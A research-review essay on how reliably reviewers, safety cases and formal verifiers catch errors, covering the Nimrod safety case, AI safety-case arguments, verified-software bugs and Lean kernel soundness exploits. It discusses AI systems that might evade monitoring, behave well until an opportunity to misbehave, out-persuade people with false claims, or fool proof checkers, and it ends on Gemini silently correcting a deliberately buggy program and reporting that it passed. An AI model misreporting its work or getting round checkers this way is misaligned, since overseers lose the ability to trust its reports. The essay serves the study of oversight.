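A reviewer who checks only the proof may miss a mistake in the statement it is supposed to prove. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated 50 theorems from this leading journal into a formal language by hand, reviewed the translations, and then asked AI systems to look for mistakes. In 11 cases the translation was wrong. In another seven the published theorem was false as written, because the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

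Mathematicians made similar mistakes in FrontierMath, a set of 350 difficult problems for testing AI systems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review for the organisation Epoch AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12, which is 42% of the set (*Benchmarks in Leipzig*, 2026), so in this case the AI-assisted review hadn't exaggerated the problem.

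These errors resemble a false modelling claim. An AI system can evidently help find them in theorems by comparing two texts, but nobody has a complete text to compare with a formal definition of "harm".

### Planted errors and natural ones

The detection rate in a planted-error trial depends on who plants the errors. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. Litvak needed several more attempts, which included deleting text, to make the test hard. The 71% therefore reflects Litvak's choice of errors as well as the model's ability.

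How many mistakes we estimate in a published AI paper depends on whether natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. The system in *To Err Is Human* flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of the flags were right, about 3.9 of these were real. If the system found 60% of all mistakes, the average paper contained 3.9 / 0.60, or about 6.5. But the 60% comes from planted errors. If the system found only 30% of natural mistakes, the average would be about 13.

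The same calculation cannot be done for a kind of error that no system ever finds, because it would require dividing by zero. Litvak points this out about omissions. Another difficulty with a new AI architecture is that experimenters can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

Researchers can use natural errors instead. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) uses 91 real errors from 83 papers. *SnapJudge* (2026) compares proofs that reviewers had found flawed, taken from withdrawn conference papers, with proofs that reviewers had called correct. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, gave a flawed proof a worse score than a sound one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This method avoids the artificiality of planted errors, but it can include only errors that somebody has already found.

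All these trials also measure a single review, often by people with no stake in the result. Christiano's optimism is about a long evaluation in which informed critics respond to one another, which a short trial can't test. Reviewers who miss 70% of the planted errors in one reading might find most of them over several years, especially if they tried to build on the paper. But they might still miss them, as the many people who studied OCB2 missed its flaw for 14 years.

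### When persuasive arguments are wrong

Dai worried that people would find bad arguments convincing. Experiments on political persuasion show how this can happen. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change participants' minds about policy in online conversations. One group of persuaders was made up of elite debaters, including four world champions, who had time to prepare and could win £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

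The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. They made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

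Among the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues reached again five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline offers little reassurance when someone has to decide whether to release a system soon after encountering the argument.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Training an AI system to win reviewers' approval could have the same effect.

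The participants were members of the public, and in the 2026 experiments a typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes, with nobody arguing the other side. Expert reviewers with more time and an informed critic would probably be harder to mislead. But they would be in a similar position if they had time to check only a few of the many technical claims in a long safety argument.

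## Audits of written safety cases

In several industries, engineers must write a safety argument for a system before they may operate it, and someone else then reviews the argument. This document, called a safety case, is the closest established analogue to an informal safety argument about an AI system. According to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, Britain has required safety cases for nuclear installations since 1965. Britain later extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms, after a 1988 explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people.

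### How engineers build a safety case

A safety case starts from a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Its authors divide this claim into sub-claims, and divide those again, until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. They also have to explain why the evidence supports the sub-claims and why the sub-claims together establish the main claim. Tim Kelly, a York researcher whose work the manual draws on, observed that engineers often supply the evidence without this explanation.

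The manual gives a small example. One claim in the safety case for a military aircraft might be that its crews are competent to carry out their tasks. The authors could support it with three sub-claims:

- The crews are qualified. The evidence includes their course results and proof that their instructors were certified.
- They fly often enough to stay in practice. The evidence includes monthly logbook checks and records showing that enough aircraft were available.
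- Somebody assesses them regularly. The evidence includes the orders that require assessments and proof that the assessments took place.

The argument also needs a context, in this case a list of the tasks. If the squadron starts flying at night and night flying isn't on the list, all three sub-claims may still be true, but they no longer show that the crews are competent for the work they actually do.

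Authors often draw the whole argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which puts claims and evidence in boxes connected by arrows. Kelly warned that readers are easily dazzled by these diagrams and may stop judging the reasoning.

### Fallacies in three published cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues checked safety arguments for faulty reasoning. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. One concerned a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, another concerned a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and the third was a preliminary study for managing European airspace as a whole. Two reviewers read each argument separately, marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

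| Kind of fallacy | Vertical spacing | Waste store | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that doesn't bear on the claim | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Missing key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Generalising from too little evidence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Assuming the whole is safe because its parts are | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
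| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

In the vertical spacing case, for example, the authors claimed to have direct evidence that the design of the pilots' training was valid. They gave four supporting statements, but three said only that somebody had specified various aspects of the training, which can also be true of a badly designed course.

The whole-airspace study argued that the airspace would be safe because each region would be. It didn't address what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. Both reviewers noticed this gap, which resembles the flaw in OCB2, where two ways of encrypting a block were each secure alone but insecure when an attacker could use them together.

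The safety argument for the waste store was by far the best, with two fallacies in 22 pages, compared with 29 in nine pages of diagrams for vertical spacing. One of the two was a claim, made without evidence, that uncertainties had been treated pessimistically.

The two reviewers often marked different things. Some of the difference is superficial, because 15 of the fallacies in the vertical spacing case were the same inference repeated, and one reviewer stopped marking it after the first few. If we count that inference once, the reviewers found 31 distinct fallacies in the three cases. Reviewer A found 24, reviewer B found 12, and only five were on both lists. B therefore found about a fifth of the fallacies that A found. If B also found about a fifth of all the fallacies, there were about 58 (12 × 24/5), and the two reviewers together missed nearly half. The true number could be higher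 if some fallacies are hard for anyone to see, or lower if B noticed some of A's fallacies and considered the reasoning acceptable.

Greenwell and colleagues chose their three safety cases for readability, and two were preliminary, so the findings can't be used to estimate how common fallacies are in safety cases generally. They also judged only the form of the arguments, not whether the airspace or the waste store would be safe, so their study doesn't show how many of the 45 fallacies mattered.

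### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who investigated the wider causes, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage into a bay, and ignited on a hot-air duct. There was at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft had failed.

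The aerospace company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The military manual lists several false statements the safety case made about the danger of fire.

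| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system in the bay would detect and put out a fire | The bay had no such system |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, couplings on operational aircraft leaked about once a fortnight |

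The last figure was wrong by a very large factor. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. If we read the safety case's figure as a rate per aircraft, 26 leaks a year would require 26 million flying hours, or about 3,000 aircraft flying continuously all year.

These are mostly model mismatches. If the duct had been used only during engine start, one could reasonably have inferred that it was unlikely to ignite fuel during refuelling. A reviewer who looked only for fallacies, as Greenwell and colleagues did, would have had little reason to object. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected most of the statements immediately, but operators at the Nimrod's base in Scotland didn't know the safety case existed.

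Other faults were visible to anyone who read the documents. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Fire from the hot-air duct was among them. BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later classified the fire hazard as tolerable.

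Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. To people who already believe an aircraft is safe, writing a safety case is just paperwork, and checking whether the bay really has a fire extinguisher seems pointless. The mistaken belief that the bay had one may then have made it seem less important to think further about fire.

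The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The duct dated from about 1969, but British Aerospace added the air-conditioning supply in about 1979 and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. By the time the safety case was complete, the fleet had flown with all three in place for only about 16 years. A hot-air duct had also burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, during work on the safety case.

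Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking off their list of fallacies because an author is very unlikely to write it explicitly into a safety argument. People at BAE Systems and the ministry assumed safety and so left things unchecked, which a reviewer can't discover by examining the inferences on the page.

### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, studied safety cases after advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she criticised regulators' use of them. She thinks safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes and to interpret new evidence in its favour.

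Leveson (2014) summarised the objection in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*. Confirmation bias leads authors to write incorrect safety cases, and most of the published ones she had seen were incorrect. Reviewers have the same bias. No regulator can be an expert on every kind of argument an applicant might use, so she suspects that regulators accept some arguments because they sound good. She recalled a European regulator who relied on applicants' probability calculations because the systems had become too complex for regulators to understand. When she asked how regulators could then tell whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

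*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out that her criticisms are close to Haddon-Cave's. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reject some common complaints, such as that engineers write them only at the end of development, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further and reports research showing that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

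Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, responded with a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They agree that good outside reviewers help, but such reviewers usually arrive late and only occasionally. The people writing a safety case therefore have to search for "defeaters", specific reasons why part of the argument might be wrong, and record each one with the reason for dismissing it. They can also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe.

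*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) mentions two types of defeater, undercutting and rebutting. Suppose someone argues that a duct can't ignite fuel because it is insulated. Pointing out that the insulation may have gaps would undercut the argument by weakening the link between the evidence and the claim. A measurement showing that the duct gets hot enough to ignite fuel would rebut the claim directly. Either defeater would have been a reason to inspect the Nimrod's duct.

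This method seems sensible, but it depends on people acting on the doubts they record. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open, in effect recording many doubts, and the ministry and QinetiQ approved the work anyway. The people who write a safety case also decide which doubts to record. Someone who is sure that a system is safe may write a weak countercase, and defeating it would make the safety case look stronger than it is.

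### Judging safety cases by their results

It is unclear whether good safety cases lead to fewer accidents. According to Habli and colleagues, nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. Leveson's 2011 paper pointed out that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates than others. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a bold statement. Offshore drilling may be dangerous under any form of regulation, and Leveson wrote in 2014 that linking countries' accident rates to their styles of regulation is "dicey at best".

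Sources disagree even about whether civil aviation uses safety cases. It is Leveson's best example of safety without them, with regulators requiring specific procedures. The Military Aviation Authority considers that civil aviation does use the principles of a safety case, but divides the argument between the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline.

A single safety case is even harder to score. According to the waste-store argument, for example, the clay would keep the store safe for ten million years. Investigators examined the Nimrod case closely because an aircraft had crashed, and few people would spend as much effort on a safety case for an aircraft that was still flying. There could be many equally poor cases for systems that have avoided accidents by luck, or that are safe for reasons not identified in their safety cases.

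In the same thread as Leveson's post, Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, suggested smaller experiments. Researchers could measure which errors reviewers find, whether writing the argument out helps or hinders them, and how much worse they do if someone first leads them to expect the system is safe. The last experiment would test Leveson's objection directly. The trials with planted errors in medical papers show that such studies are practical.

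Accident investigations provide some evidence about where safety arguments fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software or equipment failed to meet the stated safety requirements. They attribute all the software and equipment failures behind crashes to requirements that didn't cover some hazard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down, and the designers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single sensor failing.

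This supports Dai's view that the weak point is the modelling claim rather than the formal reasoning. But aircraft makers spend a lot of time and money checking that the finished system meets its requirements, which may be why so few accidents come from failures to meet them. AI developers can't yet check learned behaviour nearly as well, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect difficulties with both the requirements and the checking.

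### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to advanced AI. In this version, a developer first describes the whole system and its setting, lists unacceptable outcomes, and justifies any assumptions about the setting. The developer then divides the system into smaller parts and assesses each one alone before considering how they might cause harm together. Considering the parts together is meant to prevent the mistake in the whole-airspace study.

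They describe four types of argument that a developer could use:

- **Inability.** The system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A red team, whose members play the part of an attacker, works out how someone could use the system to cause one and designs easier test tasks. The system fails these tasks even after training on them.
- **Control.** The system might be able to cause a catastrophe, but safeguards such as monitoring prevent it. The red team tries to get past them and fails.
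- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it behaves as intended in a wide range of reliable tests and will continue to do so in use.
- **Deference.** AI advisers judge that the system is safe, and they are honest and at least as reliable as human experts.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI systems become more capable. They also rated example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. No argument got full marks on all three.

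Each type of argument depends on at least one premise that is hard to check. For an inability argument, the premise is that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the system and its users will be. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to show, since users may combine a model with other software in ways the red team never tried. Without this premise, the argument is that the system is safe because nobody has found a way for it to cause a catastrophe. Greenwell and colleagues call this "arguing from ignorance", which is a fallacy unless the author can show that the search was thorough enough.

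A trustworthiness argument has to rule out rare inputs that trigger bad behaviour, differences between tests and real use, and a system that behaves well only while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think ruling these out will probably take fundamental research advances.

One proposal for AI safety cases gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. If the risk is 10% when the safety case is flawed, the case can have at most a 1% chance of being flawed, even if there is no other risk. The proposal also allows developers to assign a probability to each claim and combine these into an overall estimate. But *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any such method would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of these methods usually offer one example with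 a plausible answer instead of an experiment.

#### The criticism from York

Safety cases have become popular in AI policy, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name and the basic idea without much of the rigor. AI researchers justify the method by its use in nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues say this justification fails if the researchers leave out the techniques those industries use.

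One of their examples comes from a template that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped to develop. It contains the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with evidence directly beneath it but no argument for why that evidence rules out every such risk. This resembles the most common fault that Greenwell and colleagues found, which was evidence with no clear connection to the claim above it. In this case, though, better reasoning might supply the connection.

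Feakins and colleagues also dispute a claim they attribute to other AI researchers, that arguments about an organisation's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. They think such arguments could matter more for highly capable systems, because people understand these systems poorly and mistakes could be catastrophic. The Nimrod case partly supports their view, because better written procedures would have achieved little among people who didn't read the reports.

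Feakins and colleagues' criticism of "risk cases" is less convincing. Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with risk cases, which would focus attention on the dangers. Clymer and colleagues propose that evaluators review a risk case alongside the safety case, as a court hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave didn't intend them as a supplement. But the ministry's decision doesn't show whether a document arguing that a system is dangerous would help reviewers find errors. Bloomfield and Rushby's countercases have much the same purpose as risk cases.

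Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected to safety cases for AI because of how they affect people's thinking, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Engineers are supposed to use safety cases this way, but the people responsible for the Nimrod case did not. Habli, who helped write the York criticism, had earlier acknowledged how little anyone knows about whether safety activities work.

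The most important disagreement is about when work on a safety case should start. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished system, which developers call safe because their tests found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not just because it passed its final tests. They want managers to consider the dangers of a new AI architecture before anyone builds it, for instance if it would perform better but make the system's reasoning harder to read. Once the system exists, redesigning it may be too expensive, and its developers will be tempted to write what Kelly called an "apologetic" safety case, which explains why each known problem is acceptable.

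## Formally verified systems and the proposal to prove AI safe

A reviewer of a safety case can reject a bad step only if they notice it. In formal verification, a computer instead checks every step of a proof that a program meets its specification. Some researchers want to use formal verification to make advanced AI safe. Engineers have already verified operating systems, data stores and cryptographic software, and the bugs in those systems suggest what such proofs could do for AI.

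### Where the bugs were in verified software

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research systems. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent even if a computer crashes or the network loses messages. The protocols that ensure this are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the verified protocols.

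| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server expected to receive each request in one piece, and crashed when it got only part of one |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool overlooked the message that the prover had crashed, and reported success |

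The last example meant that any program could pass verification, even one that asserted something false. To show that the gap in IronFleet's specification mattered, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server so that it would execute duplicate requests again. The altered server still passed verification, but it could now process a payment twice if the network delivered the request twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because the property they set out to prove didn't cover duplicate requests.

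Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems. They found 12 protocol bugs in about 550 reports and took this as evidence that verification helps, since even mature software still had them. But these were only about 2% of the total, and most of the other bugs were in storage and management tools, which the verified prototypes mostly lacked.

A more recent test, reported in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a similar result. Ten AI agents had written a file compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. Another AI agent then attacked it with 105 million test inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find one in the software that runs all Lean programs. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash lean-zip, because nobody had verified the part that reads archives.

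One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. This would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged. People who rely on the theorem therefore need to read its statement as well as check that it has a proof.

### Spectre and the seL4 kernel

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. In 2013 researchers published a machine-checked proof that information can pass between programs only where the security policy allows it.

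Five years later, other researchers announced Spectre, an attack on processors that save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and running them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in a fast memory called the cache. An attacker can make the processor fetch data from a location that depends on a secret, then time their own reads to see which location now loads faster, revealing the secret.

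The theorem that researchers proved for seL4 concerned information passing through stored values and explicitly left out fine-grained timing. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security guarantees for software, therefore goes a little too far when it describes Spectre as violating the proven property. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the hardware model doesn't capture every channel. It also lists about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proofs assume is correct.

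Spectre therefore exploited a mismatch between the proof's hardware model and real processors, which seL4's developers had partly disclosed. Researchers are now trying to prove that seL4 also prevents timing leaks. Their proof depends on a new contract specifying how the hardware behaves, and they will need to show separately that real processors satisfy it.

### Errors in verified cryptographic libraries

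*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a verified-cryptography company that the paper calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

One of the four concerned ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. To decompress a d-bit number y, ML-KEM multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A programmer can round by adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and dropping the remainder. Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead, which is the right number for compression, where the divisor is 3329. If y = 0 and d = 4, the correct calculation is 8/16, which rounds down to 0, but the specification gave 1664/16, or 104.

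The program itself used the right number, so nobody should have been able to prove that it met this specification. But according to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), Cryspen had set its software to accept the relevant proofs without checking them. By default, the software also skipped the proof of a false lemma stating that 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed that part of the library as fully verified.

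Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells security audits and was in a public quarrel with Cryspen at the time, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan gave the developers' view in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), just before these errors became public. He wrote that bugs in a verified library usually appear in its unverified parts. HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux, has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code.

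Clearly documenting what has been verified and routinely running the proofs would prevent some of these problems. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in both practices.

However, running the proofs isn't always enough. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) examined a zero-knowledge proof system with machine-checked security proofs and found an attack that made honest verifiers accept false statements. The formal definition of zero knowledge was also so weak that a verifier could recover the prover's secret.

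The code people run may also differ from the version the checker verifies. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, the tool that translates some of Cryspen's code into a language for proofs. Kobeissi wrote five programs that passed their tests and translated without warnings, but had security gaps the tests couldn't detect.

Trying to prove a program correct can still expose bugs that testing misses. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), an AI agent couldn't complete a proof about a hash function. The code sometimes produced a few wrong bytes when another program asked for the output in several pieces. The output was correct when requested all at once, so a simple test would have missed the bug. The agent drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

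### A forged proof about a quantum circuit

In spring 2026 Google's Quantum AI group announced an unusually efficient quantum circuit for a key step in breaking elliptic curve cryptography. Google kept the circuit secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. The proof concerned an ordinary computer program that simulates a circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stops if any answer is wrong, and measures the resources the circuit would need to run. Anyone could confirm that the program had run on some circuit and output certain resource figures.

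Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result, which it describes in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*.

| Reported cost | Google's low-gate circuit | Google's low-qubit circuit | Forged circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Quantum bits (qubits) | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

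The forged circuit actually used nearly six million Toffoli gates, which are operations that take a lot of resources on quantum hardware. Google's program identified each operation by a number but didn't check that the number was valid. With certain invalid numbers, it performed a Toffoli gate without counting it.

The program also let a gate use the same qubit for its inputs and its output. A Toffoli gate replaces a qubit c with c ⊕ (a AND b). If a, b and c are the same qubit, the result is always 0, so the gate erases the qubit. Real quantum gates have to be reversible, so they can't do this. Without the reversibility requirement, Trail of Bits could build a much simpler circuit.

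The cryptography worked as intended. The forged proof correctly showed that Google's program had run and reported those figures. But the modelling claim was false, because the figures no longer measured the resources that a possible quantum circuit would need. Google fixed the program, and its own scientific result was unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

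### The proposal to prove AI safe

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI systems that surpass people, because no system can do what is provably impossible. They want powerful software to come with a proof that it meets a specification, and they want computer chips to run only software that has one. They expect most of this software to be ordinary code, because neural networks seem too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms and turn them into code with proofs.

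This plan is attractive mainly because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A 300-line program can check proofs in one proof language. People therefore wouldn't need to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. An AI system trained to win approval may get better at persuading human reviewers, but a correct checker rejects every invalid proof, however persuasive it is.

Length also affects the reliability of a formal proof less than that of an informal argument. In the collider analysis, each of about 30 steps was another chance to make a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2005 that a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, as long as the underlying logic is consistent. MIRI quoted him in its 2013 statement *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*.

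The usual practical objection is cost. Yao's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), which Tegmark supervised, still describes verified code as too expensive for most commercial software. But AI is quickly reducing the cost. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI system that produced the internal specifications and proofs for existing cryptographic code in 11.4 hours for $466.99. People still had to supply the top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts, and the proofs didn't cover processor-specific versions of the code.

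In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general framework, "guaranteed safe AI", with three parts:

- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **Specification.** A precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier.** A method of showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. It might give a complete proof or only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

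The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found fit this division quite well. Eleven came from wrong assumptions about the program's surroundings, two from specifications and three from verification tools.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given the stated assumptions. It adds that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

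### Could an AI system fool the checker?

Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving a false theorem. This is true of mathematics, but some programs that check proofs can accept a proof of a false theorem.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a statement about sequences of whole numbers. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that it passed both Lean's core checker and Nanoda, a separately written one. According to a notice from Lean (2026), the proof exploited one bug in Lean and an unrelated one in Nanoda. A proof could also exploit the Lean bug when checked with comparator, a tool designed for proofs from untrusted sources.

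skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account, which mentions that Kumar had help from AI and that they pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

A few weeks later a different bug allowed a tiny fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Under Lean's logical rules a certain piece of text was empty, but Lean's compiled code returned a whole sentence. Anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on the compiler, which could have made a careful reader suspicious, whereas Lean listed no extra assumptions for Kumar's disproof.

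These bugs show that a second checker is less independent than it seems if someone can attack both. Still, the verifier is probably the easiest of the three parts to improve, because a checker's core is small, many people can study it, and if it accepts a proof of a false statement, it clearly has a bug. Lean's developers have promised more testing and more independent checkers.

### Modelling the physical world

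The world model is much harder. One critic argued in 2024 that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the world. For instance, the engineers behind NASA's Perseverance lander used formal verification to show that internal bugs wouldn't make its software fail, but they didn't prove that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

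The critic's main example was a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone might require simulating their whole body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the starting data would be just as difficult. Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

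Even with such a proof, a buyer would have to know that it described their actual machine, which might have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect. Someone using an AI system over the internet couldn't inspect the hardware at all.

Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He also said physicists already have complete laws for everyday phenomena. Others objected that engineers rarely derive a machine's behaviour from those laws. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and rely heavily on measurements.

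Another defender thought the critic had attacked a stronger claim than the one researchers were making. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested narrower and much more realistic guarantees, such as that a synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens, or that AI chips stop working outside a permitted area. But Tegmark and Omohundro had written that AI for biochemical design would produce only designs "provably safe for humans", so the critic hadn't invented the stronger claim. The narrower guarantee doesn't establish this, because a synthesiser that blocks every pathogen on a list might still make a new one.

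Omohundro also argued that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property a system has must have a proof. The theorem guarantees a proof of whatever follows logically from a set of axioms. To apply it to a machine, we need axioms that describe the machine and its surroundings accurately enough to imply that it is safe, which is the problem the critic raised.

Proving only a limit on the probability of harm doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the chance that the world model is wrong may be much larger than that limit. Ord and colleagues made the same point about informal arguments.

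### Saying what "safe" means

In January 2026 some experienced proof engineers warned that formal work can be sloppy too. They had asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it had passed. An AI system asked to prove a complicated program safe might similarly prove something about a simpler program instead.

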